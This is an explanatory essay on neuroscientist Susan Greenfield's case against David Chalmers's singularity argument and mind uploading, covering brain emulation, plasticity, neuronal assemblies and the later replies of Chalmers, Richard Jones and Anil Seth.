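# Susan Greenfield's neuroscientific case against the singularity and mind uploading

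## The argument Greenfield was answering

Susan Greenfield is a British neuroscientist, an emeritus professor of pharmacology at Oxford and a member of the House of Lords. Her *The singularity* (2012), a seven-page commentary in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, offers what she calls "reality checks" on a long article by the philosopher David Chalmers. She denies that the brain works by computation and doubts that anyone could transfer a mind from a brain to a computer.

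Two years earlier, in the same journal, Chalmers (2010) had published *The Singularity*, which set out as numbered premises an idea previously discussed mostly on internet forums and in popular books. Anyone who rejected the conclusion would now have to say which premise was false. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the first would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good called this an intelligence explosion. The word singularity came later, from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and Chalmers uses it only for Good's mechanism.

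That excludes the speed explosion, a second idea often paired with the intelligence explosion. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers run on the computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total (2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4). Physics rules out infinitely many doublings. Chalmers holds that either explosion could, logically, happen without the other.

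### From AI to AI++

The argument needs three grades of machine. AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. With these in hand, the argument runs:

1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
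3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and "before too long" is the sum of the three waits. The timetable is deliberately loose. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers thought the bottleneck was software, said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half. An objector who shows only that some technique is far out of reach today has not yet contradicted him.

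A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a general loss of interest, and an effective ban. Chalmers thought that the most likely defeaters were motivational. He kept the definition narrow because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if anything that prevented a singularity counted as a defeater. This matters for Greenfield's case. If some fact about neurons made brains impossible to copy, it would have to count against a premise rather than as a defeater, because the capacity would never have existed.

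The second premise depends on methods that engineers can improve. If a learning algorithm produces AI, a better algorithm or a longer course of learning should produce AI+. Copying brains is not obviously such a method, since past a certain point a more faithful copy of a human brain would not be more intelligent. Chalmers concedes this and gives brain emulation a supporting role here. He suggests that emulated brains might run on faster hardware or work in large clusters, or might teach researchers enough about cognition to find another route to AI+.

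Good's reasoning supplies the third premise, which depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. If every AIₙ can create an AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least δ, then enough steps will reach AI++. But if a 10% gain yields only 5% at the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain will be little more than a fifth, however many generations follow. Chalmers answers that small differences between human designers already make large differences in what they design, as when Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, is compared with an average person. This analogy is rather thin support for the premise that drives the intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his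 2012 answer to the commentators, Chalmers noted with mild disappointment that none of them had focused on the point.

### Copying a brain, and other ways to build AI

Greenfield's quarrel is with the support for the first premise. Chalmers offers two arguments for it, and the one about brains goes like this:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
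3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

By a machine he means a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ seems to fit that description, and he sees no reason to exempt the brain. The definition doesn't require the brain to resemble a digital computer. Emulating a system means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves. For the second step, he reasons that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and that simulating a machine's microphysics is one way to emulate it. He adds that biologists keep getting better at understanding and simulating living systems, with no limit in sight.

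The third step is nearly true by definition, because Chalmers stipulates that, for this argument, intelligence means behaviour and dispositions to behave. This lets him set aside the objection, made by the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, that even a perfect emulation might have no mind. He replies that a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world anyway. Other critics had denied that computation could capture human thought at all. The physicist Roger Penrose, for instance, held that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can follow. Chalmers replies that, if so, engineers could build a device that uses the same processes, since an AI need not be a computer in the ordinary sense. He takes most seriously the objection that the brain is not mechanical at all and that some nonphysical process helps to drive behaviour. He finds little evidence for this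 but does not consider the question entirely settled.

Greenfield raised nothing of that last kind. In *Introduction*, the guest editor's survey of the commentaries, Awret (2012) reports that she rejects the first two steps because she thinks the brain is non-computational and that replacing neurons one by one, though conceivable, is meaningless in practice.

The other argument for the first premise starts from evolution, which produced human-level intelligence mechanically, without miracles or foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce such intelligence too, and much faster. Chalmers mentioned several methods that don't require copying a brain. One is artificial evolution, in which programs vary and the better ones survive. Another is machine learning, in which researchers build an initial system and a learning algorithm, and the system then learns from exposure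 to the right environment. He doubted that programmers would succeed by writing an AI by hand, and he admitted that every path had so far proved surprisingly difficult.

In his reply, Chalmers relied mainly on the emulation argument and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly because human intelligence might have been an extraordinary piece of luck. Greenfield was therefore aiming at the argument Chalmers relied on most. But the first premise requires only one method to work, so if machine learning produced AI, the premise would be true even if no one ever emulated a brain.

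### Uploading

In the last part of the article, Chalmers returns to emulation for a different purpose. He asks what place humans could have in a world with AI++, and he prefers that they join it as equals. Biological brains are probably too slow for that, so in the long run people would have to move from brain to computer. This is mind uploading, and he describes several kinds.

In destructive uploading, technicians would freeze a brain, analyse it layer by layer to record where the neurons lie and how they connect, and load the record into a computer model. The model would also have to simulate accurately how neurons behave over time, and Greenfield's objection that neurons change applies to this simulation. Gradual uploading would keep the brain running while a tiny device attached itself to one neuron, learned its behaviour and connections, replaced it, and moved on to the next until no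 neurons were left. Reconstructive uploading would not need a brain. A superintelligence would reconstruct something close to the original person from surviving records, such as scans, genetic material, video, writings and the memories of friends. Nondestructive uploading would scan a living brain and leave it intact, but in 2010 Chalmers saw no imaging technology on the horizon that was fine enough.

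All of these raise the question of whether the upload would be conscious, that is, whether there would be anything it is like to be it. Defining intelligence by behaviour doesn't answer this question, because however intelligently a machine behaves, it might still not be conscious.

### Gradual replacement and fading qualia

Chalmers, who reprinted this part of the article as *Mind Uploading* (2014), answers it by going through gradual uploading one step at a time. First, an artificial part replaces one neuron and turns the same inputs into the same outputs. The neighbouring neurons receive the signals they would have received anyway, so they respond in the same way, and the person goes on talking and acting as before. Then a second neuron is replaced, and a third, along with any other components that matter, including ones smaller than a neuron. At the end nothing biological remains in the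 brain, but its pattern of causes and effects is unchanged, and a person who said she was conscious at the start still says so.

Her consciousness might have vanished suddenly along the way, it might have faded, or it might have stayed.

If her experience vanished when one particular part was replaced, that part could instead be replaced in ten smaller pieces. Her experience would then either fade over the ten replacements or vanish at one of them, and that piece could be divided in turn. Someone who insists on sudden disappearance must eventually hold that replacing a single neuron, or some fragment of one, can end her experience entirely. Chalmers finds this extremely unlikely.

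If consciousness faded gradually during the replacement, the person would at the halfway point still have some qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red, but fewer or poorer ones. Perhaps she would experience the world in black and white. But because every new part does what the old one did, she would still sort red apples from green ones and insist that nothing had changed. Plausibly she would believe it too. She would then be a conscious person whose faculties all worked as they always had, but who was badly wrong about her own experience. Chalmers finds this hard to take seriously and concludes that by far the best hypothesis is that full consciousness remains throughout, in which case a complete upload would also be conscious.

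Chalmers takes the reasoning to favour functionalism, the view that mental states depend on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of. The rival view, biological naturalism, holds that consciousness depends on properties of living systems that computation alone does not supply. Its defenders point out that a simulated rainstorm is not wet. Chalmers agrees, but replies that a simulated computer really is a computer. He thinks consciousness is also a property that any system with the same organisation would share. He grants that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but says the same is true of neurons.

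This falls short of a proof, and Chalmers did not present it as one. In 2012 he wrote that fading qualia are strange but "not logically impossible", and he called the reasons the thought experiment supplies "nonconclusive". He also predicted that people would stop doubting once their friends had come through partial uploading and were behaving normally. No doubt they would, but friends who had lost all experience would be just as convincing, because they would behave the same way. More important for Greenfield, the thought experiment starts from the assumption that artificial parts can do everything neurons do, so it cannot be evidence for that assumption. Chalmers acknowledges that the assumption is a substantive claim, and that if a neuron's behaviour is not computable, no program can duplicate it.

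Even a conscious upload might be a different person from the original. A perfect twin would have the same organisation as the original and still be a different person, so preserving the organisation does not guarantee survival. But if silicon circuits replace 1% of a man's brain every month for a hundred months, it is hard to say in which month he would have died. Chalmers was reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but he said he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading.

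### The symposium

The exchange with Greenfield began at a party at the end of a 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, where Chalmers had lectured on the singularity. Awret recalls agreeing with him there that the subject would suit a special issue. Enough commentaries arrived to fill two issues, which both appeared in 2012, and Awret (2016) collected them in a book, *The Singularity*. Reviewing the book in *AI vs IQ*, Cave picked out Greenfield's denial that computation can ever lead to understanding, let alone wisdom.

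By the count in Chalmers's reply there were 26 contributions. Nine of the authors were academic philosophers and eight were AI researchers, with a scattering from physics, economics, psychology and elsewhere. Under neuroscience he lists one name, Greenfield's. He also sorted the articles by attitude. About four were wholeheartedly in favour of the claim that a singularity is likely, another eleven or so leaned that way or discussed it with sympathy, three were mildly sceptical, and about seven were wholehearted sceptics, Greenfield among them. (That makes 25. The philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote about consciousness, is in none of the groups.)

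Greenfield took her framework from the three questions that close Chalmers's 2010 article. The first was whether there will be a singularity. Chalmers had answered that it was certainly not out of the question, and that the main obstacles were likely to be motivation rather than capacity. The second was how people should negotiate it. He had answered that they should do so very carefully, by giving machines appropriate values and building the first ones inside virtual worlds. The third was how people could find a place in the world that followed. He had proposed gradual uploading and then enhancement for those still alive, and reconstruction from records for those who were not.

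## Greenfield's argument from the biology of the brain

In her abstract, Greenfield promises a "personal scientific take" on these three questions and calls the philosophy she is checking elegant and challenging. She gives her answers only in the commentary itself. This account of them is based on the abstract and on what Awret and Chalmers report.

### The claims of the 2012 commentary

Greenfield disputes the emulation argument's second premise, that people will be able to emulate the brain. Awret instead counts her claim that the brain is non-computational as a rejection of the first premise, that the brain is a machine. The claim doesn't fit there very well, because anything that follows laws is a machine in Chalmers's sense, even a river, which computes nothing. To contradict the first premise, Greenfield would have to hold that something in the brain escapes physical law, and she evidently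 doesn't. Whitehead (2010), in *Six Keynote Papers on Consciousness with some Comments on their Social Implications*, reports that at a 2009 conference in Hong Kong she called herself a physicalist, meaning that she thinks consciousness arises from physical processes in the brain.

The argument depends heavily on what "non-computational" means. It could mean that no program could reproduce what the brain does, which would rule out emulation on a computer, but neither Awret nor Chalmers reports an argument for this claim. It could also mean only that the brain isn't organised like a digital computer. Hardly anyone disputes that, and it wouldn't rule out emulation, since forecasters simulate the weather every day even though it isn't organised like a computer either.

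According to Chalmers, Greenfield argues that neurons have a "dynamic plasticity". They adapt to new situations, so an engineer can't treat them as fixed components. A simulation would need all the chemical and biochemical machinery that makes this adaptation possible. This is a problem for gradual replacement, because an artificial part that matched its neuron perfectly when installed would later be wrong if the neuron would have changed and the part had not. But in Awret's summary, Greenfield grants that the scenario is "conceptually logical and plausible". This concession leaves her able to object only that replacement is unfeasible or useless.

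Greenfield also objected that intelligence is more than information processing. Chalmers lists her among three commentators who said so, each worried that AI would omit something different. Greenfield worried that it would omit understanding. Chalmers credits the worry about omitting the body to the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, though Greenfield had voiced it years before. Awret adds that Greenfield thinks consciousness is crucial for values, understanding and "wisdom". If Greenfield is right, Chalmers's advice to give machines appropriate values would be hard to follow with a machine that had no experiences. Neither Chalmers nor Awret says whether she drew that conclusion, or how she argued that consciousness is crucial for these things. Greenfield also complained that Chalmers never defined the singularity, but he replies that he did so in his first sentence.

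This gives little detail, but Greenfield had been explaining her views on brains and computers in public since the 1990s. Those statements show the reasoning behind such claims, though they can't establish what she wrote in 2012.

### Dopamine in silicon

In *The Brain as a Computer*, a public lecture at Gresham College in London on 27 November 1997, Greenfield (1997) asked whether computers could help explain consciousness. She began by explaining why people had found it tempting to compare the brain to a computer. A neuron generates an electrical signal when electrically charged atoms, called ions, move into or out of the cell. When the signal reaches the end of the neuron, it releases a chemical called a transmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and causes ions to move into or out of the next cell. Some transmitters trigger a new signal there and others suppress one. To researchers in the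 1960s and 1970s, this looked a lot like the on and off states of a digital switch.

Greenfield granted that some parts of the brain do work like a computer. Her example was the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate senses and movement. It lets an experienced driver brake at a red light without consciously deciding to. But she complained that computer models had worked best for processes like this, which people carry out without awareness.

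She used Parkinson's disease, in which patients want to move but cannot, to discuss movements that begin with a person's own intention. The main cause of the disease is a shortage of the transmitter dopamine in one population of neurons. Schizophrenia involves a functional excess of dopamine elsewhere in the brain. Drugs that target dopamine in one of these areas also affect it in the other. L-DOPA, which boosts dopamine in Parkinson's patients, can cause hallucinations, and chlorpromazine, which blocks dopamine in people with schizophrenia, can disturb their movements much as Parkinson's does.

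A computer model of dopamine would have to do more than let it excite or inhibit the next unit, because other transmitters do that too and play no part in either disease. Dopamine's effect also depends on which molecular target it meets. Sometimes it modulates instead, biasing a neuron's response to other signals while having no effect by itself. Modulation lasts for seconds or minutes, perhaps hours. Greenfield allowed that a modeller could give dopamine a "ten-times enhancing action", but she couldn't see how anyone would include all of its simultaneous actions, region by region, while excluding the similar actions of every other transmitter. She thought that a transmitter's chemical identity mattered to experience, since Prozac, morphine and amphetamine work in different ways and produce different conscious states.

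Greenfield's argument is strong against the simple neural models of the time but much weaker against emulation, because a modeller could in principle write down everything she lists. A program can keep a separate quantity for each transmitter, molecular target and region, with rules for how each affects the others. Nobody in 1997 could have supplied all those values, which is a good reason to expect emulation to take a long time.

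Greenfield said it "might well be the case" that brain tissue has emergent properties (properties of the whole and not of its parts) that no other material could realistically reproduce. She agreed with the modellers that consciousness emerges from elements that are not conscious, and she called it a tautology that a synthetic brain identical to a rabbit's would have a rabbit's consciousness. But she rejected the inference that anyone who doubts a brain can be built must believe in vitalism, the old idea that living things contain an irreducible life force. A person can think the brain is entirely physical and still suspect that only brain tissue can produce consciousness.

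Much of the lecture was about consciousness rather than copying. Greenfield argued that behaviour is a poor test for consciousness. A machine passes Alan Turing's test if an interviewer can't tell it from a person, but a dog or a one-year-old child would fail, and an actor who plays Hamlet doesn't have Hamlet's consciousness. Some people expected machines to become conscious once they were complex enough, and she challenged them to say, at least hypothetically, what the extra ingredient would be. She also asked what a silicon system that became conscious by itself would teach researchers that a real brain could not.

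Greenfield admitted that she had no inkling how non-conscious elements give rise to experience, in silicon or in the brain. This weakens her argument, because if nobody knows what makes neurons conscious, she cannot rule out that silicon has it too.

### Bodies, experience and understanding

Two years later, in 1999, Greenfield was blunter, calling the idea of a conscious robot "ridiculous" (quoted in Murphy, 2015, *Susan Greenfield & John Searle on Artificial Consciousness*). She said consciousness involves "trafficking a myriad of chemicals" between brain and body, so a conscious robot would need a body with the whole range of chemicals and a brain whose three-dimensional structure survived "to the very last connection". This is a demanding form of embodiment, the view that mind depends on a body and its exchanges with the brain and the world.

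Murphy calls Greenfield's position the exact opposite of functionalism and finds it more extreme than that of John Searle, who allowed that some nonbiological material might duplicate the causal powers of a brain. He also wonders why anyone would build so complete a replica. People who want to upload themselves would answer that they want to survive, but a replica with its own flesh and hormones would largely defeat the purpose of moving to a computer. In the remark as Murphy quotes it, Greenfield lists what a builder would have to include but does not show that nothing less would work.

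In *Inside a neuroscientist's mind*, an interview with Bainbridge from about 2016, Greenfield again began with chemistry. She said that different transmitters give biological systems a "qualitative dimension", and that the immune and hormonal systems are part of the same body, so the brain's connectivity changes all the time. "We don't work computationally," she said. In her view, computers are very good at processing information, while people are good at knowledge, because they have consciousness, insight and imagination, and because each of them joins up a lifetime of experience in a unique way. She also cited Roger Penrose as saying that there are no algorithms for common sense and intuition. Hormones and changing connections don't support this separate argument, since nothing about a hormone suggests that its effects can't be calculated.

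Greenfield had said more about what she means by understanding in *Susan Greenfield*, a 2013 interview with Brown about children and screens. "Information is not knowledge," she told him. When she was sixteen, she made her three-year-old brother learn long passages of Shakespeare, and he recited them "like a parrot". To understand Macbeth's line about the brief candle, a person has to see the candle going out as a life ending. For Greenfield, true intelligence is this ability to see one thing in terms of another.

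She was talking about education, not machines, but the definition is useful because it mentions neither neurons nor consciousness. Anyone can test a machine for this ability by asking it about the candle, and the result doesn't follow from what the machine is made of. If understanding also requires consciousness, as Awret says she held in 2012, the candle example doesn't explain why. She was still discussing robots and the idea of "a mimic of consciousness" in a second interview with Brown (2020), in *Susan Greenfield*.

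### Neuronal assemblies

Greenfield's positive theory begins by separating mind from consciousness. On the BBC interview programme Hard Talk (2014), she pointed out that people lose consciousness when they sleep but don't lose their minds. She said that people with dementia gradually lose their minds but remain conscious, still enjoying ice cream and the sun on their faces.

Greenfield defines the mind as the connections between neurons that experience has made personal. A newborn sees its mother's face as a set of abstract blobs. As connections strengthen or wither with experience, the blobs become a face, and then a face that means something no other face does. Later, a wedding ring that was at first just a shiny object may become the most important thing a person owns. Even identical twins come to have different brains. PsychiatryOnline's *Convocation Speaker Calls for ‘Century of the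 Mind’* (2013) reports that she told American psychiatrists that each person's dialogue with the outside world keeps revising these connections, so no two people have ever had the same brain. This lifelong revision is what she means by plasticity.

Consciousness works on a much shorter timescale. Greenfield links it to neuronal assemblies, large groups of neurons that are briefly active together. According to Whitehead's report of her 2009 talk, these assemblies contain more than 10 million cells, which regroup over hundreds of milliseconds. She complained that functional brain imaging is too slow to catch them because its resolution is about three seconds at best.

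In *The Private Life of the Brain*, she set out her theory that the larger the assembly at a given moment, the more conscious the person is, so consciousness comes in degrees. She was already thinking this way in the Gresham lecture, when she asked whether a primitive machine's awareness would be simpler than that of a rabbit, a flea or a human foetus.

The size of an assembly depends partly on the strength of the stimulus. While a woman sleeps, for example, only small assemblies form in her brain. When her alarm clock rings, cells in the regions that handle hearing begin to fire, and the activity spreads. A loud ring drives more cells than a faint one and so sets off a larger assembly.

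The size of the assembly also depends on her existing connections. She has woken to this sound for years, and experience has linked it to the office, the train and the last time she was late. The activity spreads along those connections and recruits cells that aren't involved in hearing. A newborn in the same room would hear the same sound at the same volume, but the activity would have fewer established connections to spread along, so the assembly would be smaller.

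The chemical state of her brain also matters. In deep sleep, several of the modulators that make neurons more responsive are scarce, so the ring may recruit too few cells to wake her. A sleeping pill would also have weakened the ring's effect. Once modulator levels rise, the same ring, acting through the same connections, recruits a much larger assembly, and she wakes. Within a second or so, that assembly breaks up and another forms, perhaps triggered by the cold floor.

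Whitehead liked the film of spreading activity that Greenfield showed in Hong Kong, but doubted that assemblies were enough for consciousness. They appeared in slices of rat brain, which are unlikely to be conscious in the self-aware human sense, and they presumably form during unconscious processing as well. He also repeated a warning from another speaker, the neuroscientist Wolf Singer, that a correlation between brain activity and consciousness doesn't show which causes which, or whether something else causes both. Greenfield acknowledges this gap. On Hard Talk, she said that scientists know Prozac makes more of the transmitter serotonin available, but not why more serotonin should turn into a feeling of well-being.

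### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. It would record only the connections, and not the other things that determined the size of the sleeper's assembly. Suppose she had slept through a similar noise at three in the morning. Her connections were practically the same at three as at seven, so someone with only the map couldn't tell which noise woke her. The map would also go out of date, since her experiences the next day would change her connections. If the theory is even roughly right, a wiring diagram alone doesn't capture a mind at work, and Greenfield is right to say that neurons are not fixed components. Defenders of uploading can accept this, since Chalmers's version of destructive uploading already calls for a model of how neurons behave over time.

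But the theory doesn't show that a computer couldn't handle the rest. Let *s* stand for the stimulus, *W* for the connections and *c* for the chemical state. The size of the assembly, *A*, is then some function of all three:

*A* = *F*(*s*, *W*, *c*)

Because of plasticity, activity in turn alters *W* and *c*, so each moment helps to set up the next. Computers routinely simulate systems of this general kind. The program starts with some values, calculates the activity, updates the connections and the chemistry, and repeats. This works even though the components keep changing, as long as the programmers know the rules by which they change.

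Greenfield would need a further claim to conclude from this theory that nobody can emulate a brain. She could claim that no algorithm can calculate *F* or one of the rules for change. This would resemble Penrose's claim, but nothing she says about dopamine supports it. Or she could claim that an emulation would need more chemical detail than anyone will ever manage to measure and simulate. That is an empirical question, and the answer depends, for instance, on whether a model could treat dopamine as a concentration in each region or would have to follow individual molecules. She gave no estimate of the detail needed in the Gresham lecture, and neither Awret nor Chalmers reports one from the commentary.

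She could also accept that a computer might calculate the size of every assembly correctly but deny that the result would feel anything, because a number that stands for ten million active cells is not ten million active cells. This view is biological naturalism. Her 1999 remark about robots points towards it, and it may be closer to what she believes. But it challenges only the claim that the copy would be conscious, so someone could accept it and still think that people will one day emulate a brain.

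## Chalmers's reply and how far it succeeds

Chalmers gave Greenfield little space in his 2012 reply: part of a passage about her and two other sceptics, a paragraph on uploading, and a footnote. In responding to her, he doesn't say whether a simulated brain would feel anything, which may have been her main doubt.

Chalmers begins by crediting three of the wholehearted sceptics with tackling his arguments in detail, but he puts Greenfield among four who express their doubts "without really engaging these arguments". Awret, by contrast, matches her claims to particular premises. Both can be right, because someone can deny that people will ever emulate a brain without addressing Chalmers's reason for expecting it, which is that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky attacked that reason in the symposium, but neither Awret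 nor Chalmers reports that Greenfield did.

In the footnote, Chalmers answers her complaint that he never defined the singularity by saying that the definition is in the first sentence of his 2010 article. That sentence actually asks what happens when machines become more intelligent than humans. The second describes the intelligence explosion, and the third names it the singularity. Greenfield's complaint still fails, because the article does define the term.

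### Understanding, plasticity and bodies

Chalmers answers the objection that intelligence is more than information processing by saying that he never claimed otherwise, and that Greenfield can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout his argument. An emulated brain would then have human-level understanding, an improved method would produce systems with more of it, and those systems would create others with still more.

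The substitution works if understanding shows in what a system does, such as explaining why Macbeth compares life to a candle. It is much less convincing if understanding requires consciousness, as Awret says Greenfield believes. In 2010 Chalmers could move from emulation to AI almost by definition, because he measured intelligence by behaviour. Once "understanding" includes experience, he also has to show that the emulation would be conscious. His gradual replacement argument addresses this, but he doesn't use it here.

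He is on firmer ground with plasticity. He says that a simulation can include how neurons adapt as well as how they behave at a given moment. A very simple case is enough to show this. A program can store the strength of a connection between two neurons as a number, called its weight, and update it by a fixed rule:

change in weight = rate × input × output

Suppose the weight is 0.5, the rate is 0.1, and the signals on both sides of the connection are 1. The change is 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1, so the weight rises to 0.6 and the next signal has a fifth more effect. If the sending neuron is silent, its signal is 0 and the weight stays the same. The connection has changed with experience without anyone altering the program. A modeller could include dopamine by having it double the rate to 0.2, and the same two signals would then raise the weight from 0.5 to 0.7. Real synapses, the junctions between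 neurons, follow messier rules that nobody fully knows, but the fact that neurons change doesn't prevent a program from simulating them.

Greenfield had noted that the simulation would need all the chemical machinery behind this adaptability. Chalmers agrees, and calls the extra detail "a difference in degree rather than a difference in kind", but differences in degree can be very large. The physicist Richard Jones (2014), in *Your mind will not be uploaded*, puts the number of synapses in a human brain at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. With the lower figure and 4 bytes per synapse, the weights would fill 4 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or 400 terabytes. If each synapse needed 1,000 chemical variables, a number chosen only for illustration, the total would be 400 petabytes.

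A large data centre could store that, but updating every variable 1,000 times a second would take 10²⁰ updates a second. Someone would also have to know the rules for updating them. To upload a particular person, technicians would have to read the values from that person's brain. At a million readings a second, one value per synapse would take about three years, and 1,000 values per synapse more than 3,000 years. Someone who only wanted an AI could skip most of these measurements by starting from typical values and letting the system learn. The need for more detail is therefore a bigger problem for uploading than for the first premise of the singularity argument.

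Chalmers did offer a timetable, though in answer to Plotnitsky. He thought that by the end of this century people would simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well. He allowed another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its surroundings. These are rough guesses, which he called "seat-of-the-pants estimates", but they show how long a period his phrase "within centuries" allows. He was a little sceptical of a 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which suggested that emulation might be possible within decades.

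Chalmers answers the objection about the body in his reply to Francis Heylighen. By Awret's account, Heylighen holds that the brain does more than manipulate symbols and is inseparable from its immediate environment. He thinks that nobody can simulate senses that evolution has honed over hundreds of millions of years, and that an AI confined to a virtual world would be much less capable. Chalmers replies that engineers can build in whatever is missing. They could give the AI a robotic body and put it among other intelligent systems, or they could simulate a brain's surroundings along with the brain, though that would take more resources. Heylighen also suggested that a lack of values would slow an intelligence explosion until it levelled off. Chalmers says that Heylighen's only reason was that values need a rich environment, so the worry doesn't apply to an AI that has one.

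This is a good reply about intelligence, but Chalmers doesn't mention that it conflicts with his own safety advice. In 2010 he recommended building the first AIs inside virtual worlds, and a robot walking around a city is not in one. To follow that advice, he would have to simulate an AI's surroundings well enough, which Heylighen says nobody can do. A robot also wouldn't satisfy Greenfield, who in 1999 asked for a body with the whole range of chemicals. A simulated body with simulated hormones would come closer, if simulated hormones count.

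### Four different objections

Greenfield's commentary and earlier statements contain, or at least suggest, four claims. Each needs its own evidence, and Chalmers answers some better than others.

| Claim | What it threatens | What would establish it | Does Chalmers meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation is impractical | The premise that people will be able to emulate the brain before long | Evidence that a working copy needs more detail than anyone could measure or compute within centuries | Partly. He has a rough timetable but no estimate of the detail needed |
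| The brain is not computable | The same premise, if the emulation runs on a computer | A brain process that affects behaviour and that no program can approximate well enough | Yes, unless someone finds such a process |
| A simulation would not be conscious | No premise of the emulation argument, but the later claim that an upload would be conscious | A reason why consciousness needs something that a simulation lacks | Not in his answer to her. He relies on gradual replacement |
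| A mind needs a body | The premise that an emulated brain would be an AI | Evidence that a brain cannot think without a body, and that a robotic or simulated body will not do | Yes for intelligence, not for consciousness |

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, makes the computability claim more concrete. Brains involve continuous quantities, random events and chaotic processes, in which tiny differences grow. He says digital computers cannot calculate such things exactly but approximate them all the time. An approximation is enough for Chalmers, who told Plotnitsky that an upload has to match the brain only to within something like its ordinary background noise. A simulated brain might soon drift away from what the original would have done, as a weather simulation drifts away from the weather, and still do things the person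 might have done.

If a computer could not even approximate some brain process, Chalmers could give the same answer he gave to Penrose in 2010 and to the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord in 2012, that engineers could build a device that exploits the same process. That would preserve the prediction of AI, but it would not help anyone hoping to upload their mind to an ordinary computer.

### How much detail a copy needs

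Jones makes the practical objection much better than Greenfield did. He thinks that the brain is a computer, although one very unlike those people build, and that known physics is enough to explain it. So he can doubt uploading without claiming that the brain is non-computational. (He does speculate, very tentatively, that quantum randomness might rule it out in principle.)

He starts with the processor in a mobile phone. Engineers can predict what it will do without simulating its atoms, because they designed its circuits with clear thresholds, so that many slightly different arrangements of atoms produce the same 0 or 1. This separation between the logic and the physical detail makes it fairly easy for one chip to emulate another. Nobody designed the brain that way, and its activity continually remodels the proteins, synapses and connections that carry it. A modeller can write an equation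 for a synapse, but the numbers in it differ from one synapse to the next and change as the brain works.

The modeller would have to measure those numbers in a living brain, which no available method can do, or calculate them from the molecules. Jones argues that the molecule is the basic unit of information processing in living things. A single protein can work as a logic gate, since its activity depends on which other chemicals are attached to it. He concludes that a true simulation would have to work at the molecular scale, which no foreseeable computer could manage, and that nobody now alive will be uploaded.

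Chalmers could accept that last conclusion, since he was thinking in centuries. The weaker step is inferring that a model must include molecules because nobody designed the brain. Nobody designed rivers either, yet engineers predict their flow without tracking individual water molecules. Researchers can test whether neurons allow a similar shortcut. Seth describes measures of what he calls causal and informational closure. A higher-level description is closed if adding finer detail wouldn't improve its predictions. If brain activity were closed at the level of synapses and chemical concentrations, a modeller could ignore individual molecules. But Seth warns that closure may be partly or wholly absent in systems that evolved. If he is right about brains, my illustrative 1,000 variables per synapse could be far too few.

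In a 2022 argument that Seth discusses, the philosopher Rosa Cao asks what an artificial neuron would have to reproduce. Chalmers's thought experiment requires a silicon part that produces the same outputs as a neuron when given the same inputs, and the signals arriving at synapses are only some of those inputs. Neurons also respond to nitric oxide, a messenger that passes through cell membranes, so a silicon part would have to detect it at an enormous number of points. Seth adds that dopamine and noradrenaline also act over large areas; Greenfield used one of these transmitters as her example in 1997. He also cites Chintaluri and Vogels (2023), who showed that some neurons fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. A silicon part would have to reproduce this firing even though it would have no such compounds to clear.

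Cao's explanation is that the brain's functions evolved together in one kind of material and came to depend on each other's quirks. A replacement part that met all her requirements might have to be very similar to a living cell.

This is a bigger problem for gradual replacement than for simulating the whole brain. A device among living neurons has to deal with real nitric oxide, whereas a program could divide the simulated tissue into small blocks, store a concentration for each, and calculate how the gas spreads. Seth thinks tracking so many locations would be infeasible even in a simulation. That depends on how small the blocks have to be, and nobody has shown that they must be small enough to make the simulation infeasible.

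### Seth's biological naturalism

Seth writes mainly about consciousness, which he thinks only living systems have, though perhaps not all of them. He distinguishes it from intelligence more carefully than Greenfield did. Intelligence depends on what a system does, so a sufficiently accurate simulation of it may itself be intelligent. But simulating consciousness may not produce consciousness, just as simulating rain doesn't produce rain. Seth allows that some biological forms of intelligence may be impossible to simulate, but someone could accept nearly everything he says and still expect a singularity.

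Seth's positive case begins with cells, which continually rebuild their own components and the boundary that separates them from their surroundings. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production. Seth combines it with predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by guessing the causes of its sensory signals and correcting the guesses when they are wrong. He suggests that this ability evolved to keep the body alive by anticipating its needs and regulating its internal state, and that emotions are perceptions of how the body is doing. Even a single neuron maintains itself, so he sees no clear line between the living material and the computing.

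Greenfield's 1999 remark about robots did not explain why the body's chemistry might matter. On Seth's view, it matters because an organism uses it to stay alive.

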